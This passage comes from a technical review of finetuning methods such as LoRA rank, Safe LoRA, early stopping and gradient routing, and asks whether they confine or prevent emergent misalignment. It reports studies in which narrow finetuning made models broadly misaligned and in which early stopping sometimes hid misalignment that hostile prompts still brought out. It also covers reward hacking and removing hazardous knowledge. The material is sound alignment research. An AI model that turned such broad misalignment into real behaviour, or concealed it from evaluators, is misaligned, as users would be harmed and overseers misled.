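B has as many rows as W₀ but only r columns, and A has r rows and as many columns as W₀. The constant α scales the update. The number r is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the update can use. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the counts are:

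| Training | Trainable weights | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 | 1.56% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2 × 4,096 × 1 = 8,192 | 0.05% |

The rank of a LoRA update is only an upper limit on how many directions it uses. *Stable rank* measures how many it really uses, by dividing the sum of the squared strengths of the directions by the largest of those squares. A rank-4 update with strengths 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 103/100, or 1.03, so it acts almost like a rank-1 update. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* reports that LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than the rank the developer chose.

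### Few weights can affect many situations

At rank 1, B is a single column u and A is a single row v. For an input x, the adapter adds

α (v·x) u

A rank-1 LoRA adapter always pushes the activations along the same direction, u, and v·x determines how hard. The trained behavior stays narrow if v responds to a signal that occurs only in medical questions, but it appears everywhere if v responds to a signal that occurs whenever the assistant answers anyone. The narrow and broad adapters both have 8,192 weights. Similarly, the broad solution in the toy calculation changes a single number, a, which affects every question.

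A tiny update can have broad effects. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with rank-1 adapters on just nine layers. Six of the adapters contributed to general misalignment, and two specialized in misalignment on the training topic. Rao and colleagues misaligned the same model by training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice.

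An update with few weights can also cause a large change inside the model. Prasanth K trained adapters of different ranks on ordinary instructions and measured how far they moved the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Near the end of the network, the average shift was 321 at rank 4 and 331 at rank 32, although the rank-32 adapter had eight times as many weights. The shift spread across all dimensions of the activations.

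### Comparing ranks with full finetuning

The most direct comparison of ranks suggests that a tighter limit can make misalignment broader. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, finetuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of four ranks:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
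| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The rank-1 model showed the most general misalignment but wrote little insecure code, the behavior in its training data. Higher-rank models answered general questions with code more often, which does not count as misaligned here. Among coherent prose answers alone, the misaligned share still fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64.

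Full finetuning, which updates every weight, produced almost no general misalignment. Across four runs of each method on the chat version of the model, 0.34% of answers were misaligned after full finetuning and 3.41% after rank-32 LoRA. Changing the learning rate (the step size) and training length did not increase misalignment much for full finetuning.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to each method's capacity to learn the task. A low-rank update may be too small to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens the malicious persona the model acquired in pretraining. A full update can learn the skill directly.

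They tested this by pushing the activations toward the persona and measuring the loss on insecure code. Before finetuning, the push lowered the loss, with a slope of −0.52. After full finetuning, the slope was about −0.004, so the push had almost no effect on the loss. LoRA updates from training on insecure code were 3.7 times as concentrated on the persona direction as random updates, compared with 1.4 times for full finetuning.

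This result does not show that a high rank is safe in general. The versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion weights gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank, so a higher rank had little misalignment to remove. When Drake and Eberstadt fully finetuned the 32-billion-weight chat model on bad medical advice, 22% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They did not try low-rank adapters on the medical data. They point out that Wang and colleagues' misaligned GPT-4o models came from full finetuning, including on insecure code.

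Rao and colleagues found misalignment with both a rank-1 adapter and rank-32 adapters on all the main weight matrices. But they gave the rank-1 adapter a larger scaling constant and twice the learning rate, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of rank.

Another option is to penalize the size of the update. Drake and Eberstadt did this in full finetuning on insecure code, adding a penalty on the squared distance between the finetuned weights and the original ones, λ‖θ − θ₀‖². The strongest penalty cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to zero, which shows that a strong enough penalty prevents the model from learning the task. General misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%, but there was almost none to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would prevent it.

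### Choosing which layers to train

There is little direct evidence on which layers a developer should train, apart from Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that training only the later layers narrowed the spread of unsafe advice but not of sycophancy. The two specialized adapters in Soligo and colleagues' model suggest that an adapter's location could matter. But the model was trained with all nine adapters, so this doesn't show that training only those two would keep the behavior narrow.

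Leaving out parts of the network can also reduce how much the model learns. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adapters on the attention matrices alone learn less than adapters on all the matrices, even when both have the same number of trainable weights. Attention matrices move information between positions in the text, while the other large matrices process each position separately. A model trained with attention-only adapters may therefore look resistant to misalignment only because it learned less.

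### What LoRA preserves

LoRA often preserves a model's earlier skills. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared how well models retained their earlier abilities after full finetuning and after LoRA. After training on programming instructions, the fully finetuned model scored 0.414 and a rank-64 LoRA model scored 0.509. After training on math instructions, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 for full finetuning and 0.567 for LoRA.

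*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less than full finetuning even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, which suggests that LoRA doesn't forget less only because it learns less. But LoRA forgot more than full finetuning at large learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found a substantial loss of earlier skills with ordinary LoRA. Penalizing changes that would harm those skills recovered about four percentage points.

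LoRA does not always reduce what a model can learn. Thinking Machines found that it matched full finetuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks, probably because rewards carry little information for the weights to store. The amount of data matters more in supervised finetuning. Baseten, an AI hosting company, found that most ranks matched full finetuning on datasets of 1,000 to 30,000 examples, but ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000. Comparisons must also use a suitable learning rate for each method, and Thinking Machines' *lora primer* recommends a rate for LoRA about ten times that for full finetuning.

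Training that preserves a model's skills doesn't necessarily preserve its good behavior. LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full finetuning, but in Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment it produced more general misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also measured how far finetuning moved the chat model's activations back toward those of the model before chat training. With either method, training on secure code and training on insecure code moved the activations about equally far, but only LoRA on insecure code caused clear misalignment.

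### Safe LoRA and O-LoRA

Some versions of LoRA restrict the direction of the update as well as its rank. *Safe LoRA* (2024) introduced one that needs no extra data or training:

1. For each layer, the developer subtracts the weights of the base model from those of its safety-trained version. The difference serves as an estimate of what safety training changed.
2. After finetuning, the developer projects each layer's LoRA update onto the directions in that difference.
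3. If the original update and its projection point in sufficiently different directions, the projection replaces the update.

*Safe LoRA* reports that this reduced safety risks in two Llama chat models while keeping their task performance, even when the finetuning data were purely malicious.

O-LoRA comes from research on teaching a model several tasks in turn. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) freezes the adapters from earlier tasks and trains each new one in directions at right angles to them. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) gives the penalty as

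L_orth = ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖²

where Bᵢ belongs to an earlier adapter and Bₜ to the new one. The penalty adds up the squared dot products between their columns, so it is zero when every column of one is at right angles to every column of the other. Azarbal and colleagues adapted this by training one adapter on their alignment data and another on the task.

Both methods did poorly in their tests. For Safe LoRA, Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the difference between a chat model and its base model captures properties such as refusing harmful requests, but not honesty toward users. Chat training may even increase sycophancy, in which case the projection could preserve the sycophancy they wanted to prevent. The choice of chat and base models also matters. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that an off-the-shelf chat model was not enough to build the safety directions for Qwen2.

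Azarbal and colleagues do not explain O-LoRA's failure in detail. It probably failed in part because updates at right angles can still affect the same behavior. Suppose one adapter writes along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). Their dot product is zero, but a later layer that adds the two coordinates responds to both. An adapter trained on about 300 good answers also captures only a small part of what keeps a model well behaved, so avoiding its directions may protect very little.

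*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the idea that restricting weight updates is not enough to prevent broad misalignment. Removing a set of persona directions from the activations throughout finetuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, but removing the same directions from the weight gradients only reduced it to 26.6%. Grant and colleagues had a similar result when they removed a single direction from the gradient.

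Restricting activations also has a weakness, because the right direction may depend on the training data. Soligo and colleagues took a misalignment direction from one model and used it to suppress misalignment in models trained on other datasets. But when Li and colleagues took a direction from a version of OLMo 3.1 32B trained on insecure code and removed it from a version trained on bad medical advice, misalignment increased. Misalignment fell when they removed the medical model's own direction instead.

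Drake and Eberstadt found a similar dependence during training. When they trained adapters on insecure code, blocking the persona direction left 2.0% of coherent prose answers misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they blocked a random direction. The model still learned most of the narrow behavior. When they fully finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, they instead subtracted a multiple of the persona direction from its activations. This raised general misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. Subtracting the direction is the reverse of preventative steering, because training then has to build more of the trait into the weights.

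### Sparse memory finetuning

Another approach chooses which weights to update according to the input. It uses memory layers, which replace part of the network with a large table of slots. For each token, the model finds the slots that best match its current activations and combines the values stored in them. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a model in which one layer had a million slots, and each of its four lookups per token read 32 of them.

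Updating every slot that the training data use still causes forgetting, because some slots do general work such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot i on every batch of training data:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σ c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

c(i) is how often the training batch reads slot i, N is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and n(i) is how many of those batches read the slot. Suppose a slot receives 0.5% of the reads in a training batch and appears in 9 of 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.005 × log(1001/10), or about 0.023. A slot that receives 2% of the reads but appears in every background batch scores zero. Training updates only the slots with the highest scores.

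Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts to models with about 1.3 billion weights and then tested them on other factual questions. Scores on those questions fell by 89% after full finetuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory finetuning. The models learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory finetuning as with the other two methods.

Later tests with models built without memory layers had mixed results. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports rapid learning with little forgetting after adding memory layers to pretrained models. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights. Its score on a medical exam rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of earlier abilities stayed within about one point of the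 original. LoRA and full finetuning caused more forgetting but also improved the exam score more.

This method comes closer than LoRA to confining a change to certain situations, because updating a slot has no effect when the model does not read it. But these experiments measured forgetting, not misalignment. The model might also read slots linked to malicious characters when it processes a harmful medical answer. It would seldom read those slots on ordinary text, so the score could select them for updating.

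### Stopping early

Training for fewer steps also limits the update. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* describes the largest test of stopping early. The researchers trained 12 open models with rank-32 LoRA on insecure code, and trained matching models on secure code. They saved checkpoints about every five steps in runs of roughly 40 steps. For each run that ended in emergent misalignment, they looked for the latest checkpoint whose alignment score was not significantly worse than the secure-code model's.

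They measured how much of the task a copy had learned by the security score c of the code it wrote:

progress = (c_start − c_now) / (c_start − c_end)

If the score falls from 90 to 30 over the whole run and has reached 36 at some step, the model has learned 54/60, or 90%, of the task. Seven runs ended in emergent misalignment:

| Model | Last safe step | Task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
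| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven cases, stopping early would have avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. OpenAI's finetuning service does not give customers intermediate copies of the model, so the researchers instead trained GPT-4o with 3% of the default learning rate. The lower rate reduced misalignment by 76.5% while keeping 97.7% of task performance.

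"Safe" here means only that the test found no significant difference. The test can miss large differences when the results are noisy. For example, one fully trained DeepSeek-V3.1-Base model scored 1.34 points worse than its secure-code counterpart on a ten-point scale but did not count as misaligned, while a Qwen3-235B model with a smaller gap of 1.02 points did count as misaligned.

Early stopping failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none had a safe copy after 90% of the total drop in training loss. The last safe copies came after 38.6% of the drop on average, and one model had no safe copy at all. The medical test measured progress by training loss instead of answer quality, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those for code. Some of the alignment questions also concerned human safety, which overlaps with the medical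 task. On a separate test of truthfulness, six of the affected models had a safe copy, and four of those could still keep 90% of their progress.

A model can also retain misalignment that ordinary questions do not reveal. The researchers gave early-stopped models hostile instructions, such as telling them to be evil. Under that instruction, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code model and 74% for the fully trained one. Under three such instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 21–27% for the secure-code model and 52–53% for the fully trained one. Stopping early seems to have prevented much of the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mostly hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

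Training length also affects other defenses. *BLOCK-EM*, which penalizes changes to features that cause misalignment, worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued longer.

### Whether a better schedule would help

Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning-rate schedules for training on risky financial advice but did not find a better one. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss also had better alignment scores.

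The largest such improvement, 16 to 17 points out of 100, was on a set of only 24 questions. Zhang and colleagues found improvements of about 1.5 to 4 points on sets of at least 200 questions, so the larger gaps were probably noise. Lower training loss generally went with more misalignment, whichever schedule they used.

This result is compatible with the success of early stopping on insecure code because the two studies have different standards. Zhang and colleagues looked for better behavior at equal or lower training loss. Early stopping allows a higher loss as long as the model already performs the task nearly as well. For example, the last training steps might lower the loss mostly by making a model more confident in the insecure code it already writes. A developer could then skip those steps with little effect on the model's skill.

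The training data also differ. Financial advice is more like medical advice than like code, and on medical advice early stopping could not separate learning the task from becoming misaligned either. Mukherjee and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since shorter training on unsafe advice reduced the spread of the trained behavior mostly by weakening that behavior.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* describes misalignment as appearing late, after the model has learned most of the coding task, but Zhang and colleagues usually saw a steadier rise as training loss fell. A significance test can make a gradual rise look sudden because it misses small increases until they cross the threshold. Model size may also matter, since early stopping worked most clearly in models with more than 200 billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues tested much smaller ones. They also acknowledge that their schedules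 may never have reached a different solution.

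## Gradient routing: deciding which weights each example may change

Gradient routing lets the developer choose which weights each training example can change, whereas LoRA, frozen layers and early stopping restrict every example in the same way. The developer labels the examples that teach an unwanted skill, lets them change only a reserved group of weights, and deletes those weights after training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. Most tests in language models have tried to remove knowledge of a subject while letting the model learn everything else.

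### The masked update

The forget set holds the examples whose skill should disappear, and the retain set holds those whose skills should stay. Gradient routing multiplies the slope of the loss by a mask m that depends on the example's label:

w ← w − η m(label) ⊙ ∇L(w)

As before, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A weight changes as usual where the mask is 1 and stays the same where it is 0. The network still uses all its weights to compute an answer, including those that the example may not change.

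A network with three weights shows the effect. Its output is

ŷ(x) = r₁·g(x) + (r₂ + f)·b(x)

where g(x) is 1 for general text and 0 for biology text, and b(x) is the reverse. The developer will keep r₁ and r₂ and delete f. The correct output is 1 for both kinds of text, and the loss is ½(ŷ − 1)². The table follows one step on a general example and one on a biology example, with a step size of 0.1:

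| Stage | r₁ | r₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the general example | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the biology example, ordinary training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After the biology example, masked training | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With more steps, ordinary training ends at r₁ = 1 and r₂ = f = ½, so deleting f removes only half the biology skill. Masked training ends at r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0 and f = 1, so deleting f removes all the biology skill and leaves the output on general text at 1.

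### The first tests in language models

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on simple children's stories. The forget set, a fifth of the data, contained every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to some layers and trained the model so that selected words in the forget stories mainly changed the new neurons. They then deleted these neurons and briefly finetuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

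Data filtering, the obvious alternative, discards the labeled forest stories before training. Filtering removed the skill most robustly when every forest story had a label, but routing did better when some labels were missing. In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) reports that with half of the forest stories labeled, loss on them rose by about 0.5 with routing and 0.3 with filtering. With a quarter labeled, it rose by about 0.25 and 0.15. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

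Gradient routing with only a few labels can capture related content that was not labeled. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of the activations in the middle layers. They routed no other words, but after training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento.

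The largest model in the study had 0.7 billion weights. The researchers routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief training on web text to repair the model and brief retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology texts and 0.03 higher on web text. The deletion evidently removed some of the virology knowledge, but it also damaged the whole model, which then had to be repaired.

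### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that does less damage, which they call selective gradient masking. It sorts the training data into three classes according to how sure the developer is of the label:

| Class | Computing the answer | Computing the update | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget: clearly the unwanted subject | Whole network | Gradients of the kept weights set to zero | Removable weights |
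| Retain: clearly another subject | Removable weights set to zero | Ordinary | Kept weights |
| Unlabeled: everything else | Whole network | Ordinary | All weights |

The rule for retain examples prepares the model for the deletion. The network runs without its removable weights on these examples, so the kept weights learn to work without them. Cloud and colleagues' story model was not trained this way and needed finetuning after the deletion.

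The unlabeled class protects against labeling mistakes. Suppose a biology text is mistakenly put in the retain class of the three-weight network. Since f is set to zero, r₂ has to learn the biology by itself, and the skill remains after the deletion. If the same text is unlabeled, f contributes to the answer, and r₂ has less to learn. A developer should therefore put a text in the retain class only if it clearly belongs there. Shilov and colleagues put a quarter of the harmless data in the retain class in one experiment and a tenth in the other, and left the rest unlabeled.

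In every layer, the removable weights belong to a few attention heads, which are parts of the attention matrices, and a few hidden units, which are neurons between the other large matrices. Reserving a hidden unit means reserving the weights into and out of it. The remaining weights, including the embeddings that represent the vocabulary, normally belong to the kept group.

### Why masking activations leaks more

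Cloud and colleagues did not apply the mask to the weights directly. They applied it to the gradients of activations, which training computes on the way to the gradients of the weights. The difference matters because an activation's gradient affects only some of the weights around it. For a simple layer

h = σ(W₁x), y = W₂h

the gradient of the outgoing weights W₂ is

∂L/∂W₂ = (∂L/∂y) hᵀ

Masking a kept hidden unit's activation gradient sets its entry in ∂L/∂h to zero. This blocks updates to the unit's incoming weights in W₁, as intended, but its outgoing weights in W₂ still change because their gradient is computed without ∂L/∂h. If the unit's activation is 2 and the loss gradient at the output is 0.5, the outgoing weight's gradient is 1 with or without the mask. A biology text can therefore leave knowledge in weights that the developer intends to keep.

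Activation masking also distorts learning in earlier layers, because their gradients pass through ∂L/∂h and the mask has deleted part of it. Selective gradient masking computes every gradient normally, then discards those of the kept weights. This also blocks updates to the kept weights in W₂, and the removable weights in earlier layers receive the correct gradient. Cloud and colleagues also masked only some layers, while Shilov and colleagues masked all of them.

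Shilov and colleagues compared the versions on the same task, removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The older method was so inefficient that its final losses roughly matched those a model trained on filtered data had reached after only 20% of training. The researchers also tested two variants. One left the outgoing weights unmasked, and the other masked only the incoming weights of hidden units, which closely resembles the method *Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses to isolate memorized texts. Models trained with either variant predicted the other subjects better than models trained with full masking, but both variants removed less biology for the same performance on the other subjects.

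### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, where they knew every label. They trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens and tried to remove Spanish. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. Because Spanish has many words that English lacks, they let both languages update the embeddings.

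Deleting weights can cause a model to assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which makes the removal look more thorough than it is. Before comparing losses, the researchers therefore trained a correction for each model, consisting of one number per vocabulary entry.

They then hid the labels on some of the Spanish stories. Filtering left these unlabeled stories in the training data, and even a few of them sharply improved the model's Spanish. With selective gradient masking, the model's Spanish improved much more slowly as the share of hidden labels grew. The method also beat Cloud and colleagues' version on both languages at every share tested.

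With 1% of the Spanish hidden, the masked model ended almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Its English was slightly worse than that of the model trained with the 99% filter, and roughly as good as that model's at 80% of training. But the masked model was still worse at Spanish when the researchers compared the two at points in training where their English was equally good, so being weaker overall probably doesn't explain the difference alone.

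A real classifier also makes the opposite mistake of flagging harmless text, so the team varied both error rates. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering at most settings where the classifier missed some Spanish, and its advantage was especially large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80%. Filtering preserved English better across most of the range. Filtering is therefore the better choice if the classifier catches everything and the goal is to remove a skill without keeping a version of the model that has it.

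### Removing biology from Wikipedia

A second experiment used the errors of a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classification service assigned each article a topic, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, the team reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.

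They compared the method with two filters. The weak filter discarded biology articles. The strict one also discarded articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because these often contain biology. All models trained for the same number of steps.

The masked model had the highest loss on biology. On the three neighboring subjects, its loss was higher than the weakly filtered model's but lower than the strictly filtered model's. The weak filter left the biology in medical articles for the model to learn, while the strict filter removed the medicine along with the biology.

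On general subjects such as history and culture, both filtered models did better than a model trained on everything, because more of their training was on those subjects. The masked model did slightly worse, equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute. But at any given level of general performance during training, it had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model.

The researchers checked the losses word by word and found that the high average came from moderate increases across many biology words, rather than from a handful of words that the model predicted extremely badly. Finetuning also restored the knowledge about as slowly as it did in the strictly filtered model. The pattern was similar when they repeated the comparison with military topics as the subject to remove.

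### Absorption

Filtering and masking start from the same labels, so a missing label should in principle harm both. Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why masking suffers less. It is the tendency of unlabeled examples of a trait to update the weights where labeled examples have already placed it. They describe three steps:

1. Labeled examples build useful features in the removable weights.
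2. These features also help the network predict related, unlabeled examples, which lowers the error on them.
3. With less error left to correct, the kept weights have less reason to learn the same features.

In the three-weight network, suppose that 20% of the biology texts have no label. Every biology text moves f, but only the unlabeled ones move r₂, so f grows five times as fast and training ends at f = 5/6 and r₂ = 1/6. Deleting f leaves a sixth of the skill. Under filtering, f does not exist, and r₂ keeps growing from the unlabeled texts until it reaches 1.

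The removable weights thus play the part of an inoculation prompt or adapter, except that they learn the trait during the same training run.

Real networks can separate the two groups more strongly than this calculation suggests, because they multiply weights across layers. Suppose the removable weights contribute the product f₁f₂ and the other group contributes r₂r₃. The slope in f₁ is then proportional to f₂, and the slope in r₂ is proportional to r₃. If labeled texts have raised f₂ to 0.5 while r₃ is still 0.05, an unlabeled text changes f₁ ten times as much as r₂, so the lead of the removable weights keeps growing.

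Absorption requires the removable weights to be active when the network reads unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, a design in which each text passes through either the forget module or the retain module. Unlabeled forest stories went through the retain module, so the forget module was inactive on them, and removal failed whenever labels were missing.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in their bilingual model. They took a model trained with complete labels, gave it new stories without masks, and measured how strongly each story would change each group of weights. To compare groups of different sizes, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the weights, |∇θ|/|θ|. Spanish stories mainly changed the removable weights, and English stories mainly changed the kept ones.

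Gradient size alone doesn't seem to explain the whole result. The kept weights received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish, so if size were all that mattered, they should have learned more from unlabeled Spanish than they did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters too. They also measured a finished model, so the result doesn't show how the separation developed during training.

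In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage in a larger model. They trained networks of 800 million weights with a removable module for each of four subjects, and hid half of the labels. They measured what the model still knew about the removed subjects as the share of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss, which was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering. They attribute the difference to absorption but say nobody has tested this explanation directly in their method.

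Nardo argues that training can most easily store dangerous facts in the reserved weights, provided that these weights have enough room. If they don't, the rest of the network has to store some of the facts. A commenter on the essay expected knowledge to spread anyway, because gradients that flow back through the reserved weights would also train earlier layers. Selective gradient masking prevents this for labeled texts by freezing the kept weights in every layer, but unlabeled texts can still spread knowledge to those weights.

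### Leakage

Leakage measures how much the kept weights learn from forget examples that have no label. To calculate it, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. The results form a curve that converts a loss on Spanish into a number of Spanish training tokens. For a masked model after the deletion,

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss) / (unlabeled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training data)

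In one run, 20% of the Spanish data, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage was therefore 0.965/144, or about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because each Spanish token the filter misses trains the model normally.

The team measured leakage in models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million weights and found that it fell as the models grew, at every share of missing labels. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. The removable group had the same number of heads and hidden units in every model, so it made up a smaller part of the larger ones. Shilov and colleagues contrast this drop in leakage with data poisoning, where a roughly constant number of bad examples can influence a model of any size, so larger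 models need more accurate filters.

The trend covers only an eightfold range of model sizes, and the researchers increased the training data along with model size, so either change could explain it. The measure may also understate leakage. A model learns far more from its first Spanish tokens than from later ones, so a leakage of 1% can represent much more than 1% of the skill. The researchers also did not correct the models' word probabilities after the deletion in this experiment, so part of the high loss on Spanish may not reflect missing knowledge.

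### Blocked gradients can still act through the optimizer

Setting a gradient to zero does not cut every connection between two groups of weights. Many training runs use global gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole update when the combined gradient g is longer than a limit G. It multiplies the gradient by

min(1, G/‖g‖)

Suppose a mixed batch gives the kept weights a gradient of length 3 and the removable weights one of length 4. The combined gradient has length 5, so clipping it to length 1 scales both parts to a fifth and leaves the kept weights a gradient of length 0.6. If the removable weights had no gradient, the kept weights' gradient would have length 1 after clipping. The biology texts can therefore slow general learning even if the mask blocks all of their gradient from the kept weights.

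*After Cooperation Is Learned* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The researchers routed gradients by network part rather than by example label. One part of each network chose actions, another predicted rewards, and the two shared some layers. The researchers stopped the reward predictor's gradient from entering the shared layers. That gradient still counted toward the clipping limit, so it shrank the updates that the shared layers received from the action part.

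The block was still useful. In a trading game with rewards at four times their normal size, agents lost a cooperative strategy in all 60 runs without the block and in 4 of 60 with it. Using plain gradient descent without clipping removes the remaining connection. In routing by label, clipping each group of weights separately should also remove it. Clipping changes the length of a step but not its direction, so it cannot by itself add biology knowledge to the kept weights, but it can distort a comparison between training methods.

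The widely used Adam optimizer needs care for a different reason, which is that it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that this would cancel the changes in overall gradient size that their masks are meant to produce, so they estimate the size from the unmasked gradients. Roland and colleagues follow Shilov and colleagues in giving each group of weights its own optimizer.

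### What the method depends on

Absorption needs some correct labels. The labeled examples must train the removable weights enough to make them useful on the unlabeled examples, and the retain class must be nearly free of the unwanted subject. Spanish is an easy case because a few words can identify it. Dangerous biology is harder because it shares most of its vocabulary and many of its facts with medicine.

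Shilov and colleagues' models were also too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so the results are based on how well the models predict text. Roland and colleagues have since trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and at every size routing removed knowledge of the target subjects about as thoroughly as filtering the training data did. Removing knowledge also doesn't stop a user from supplying it in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be as vulnerable to this as models trained on filtered data.

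Routing is harder to apply to a model that has finished pretraining, because the knowledge is spread across its weights. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, used similar masks to move hazardous biology knowledge in several large pretrained models into added blocks of weights. In Intern-S2, one of these models, deleting the blocks lowered accuracy on a test of this knowledge only from 79.4% to 64.3% (guessing gives 25%). Accuracy fell to 29.6% only after a further unlearning step on the remaining weights.

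The experiments on Spanish and biology also don't show whether routing can contain a disposition, such as sycophancy or malice. A classifier can recognize a biology article by its subject, but a malicious answer can be about anything, so the labels have to identify behavior. Ward and colleagues have done this for reward hacking during reinforcement learning, in models with up to 8 billion weights.

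Gradient routing also has trouble when the same words teach both a wanted and an unwanted trait, as in the dangerous sports advice written in French. Labeling these answers as forget examples puts the French in the removable weights along with the harm. Leaving them unlabeled lets both traits into the kept weights, unless other labeled examples, such as harmful answers in English, have already trained the removable weights to produce the harm. The removable weights would then work much like Riché and colleagues' inoculation adapter.

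## Building the network from separable modules

The gradient routing described so far reserves part of an ordinary network for an unwanted skill. A developer can also build the network from separate modules, so that switching one off removes a skill and leaves the other skills working. This works only if the skill is in a known module. Some designs leave what each module learns to training, in the hope that the modules will come to match subjects. Others use labels to assign data to modules, which has been much more reliable for removing a chosen subject.

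### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already contain modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feedforward networks, named experts, in place of one large one. For each token, a router scores the experts and runs only the k with the highest scores:

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's activation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is the weight the router gives that output. This design lets a model have many parameters but use only a few of them per token. If one group of experts handled all the biology, a developer could delete that group.

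Learned routers mostly don't assign text to experts by subject. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that text from different sources, such as code and books, spread almost evenly over a model's experts. The route depended mainly on the token itself, whatever the sentence was about. For example, "have", "has" and "had" shared an expert. One expert appeared to specialize in code and math only because it handled equals signs and line breaks. The routes settled very early in training and stayed the same even after the researchers cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 20%.

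The loss does not reward dividing the work among experts by subject, because many divisions predict text equally well. Developers also add a load-balancing term, which penalizes uneven use of the experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) point out in *EMO* that developers often compute this term over only a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens toward many experts.

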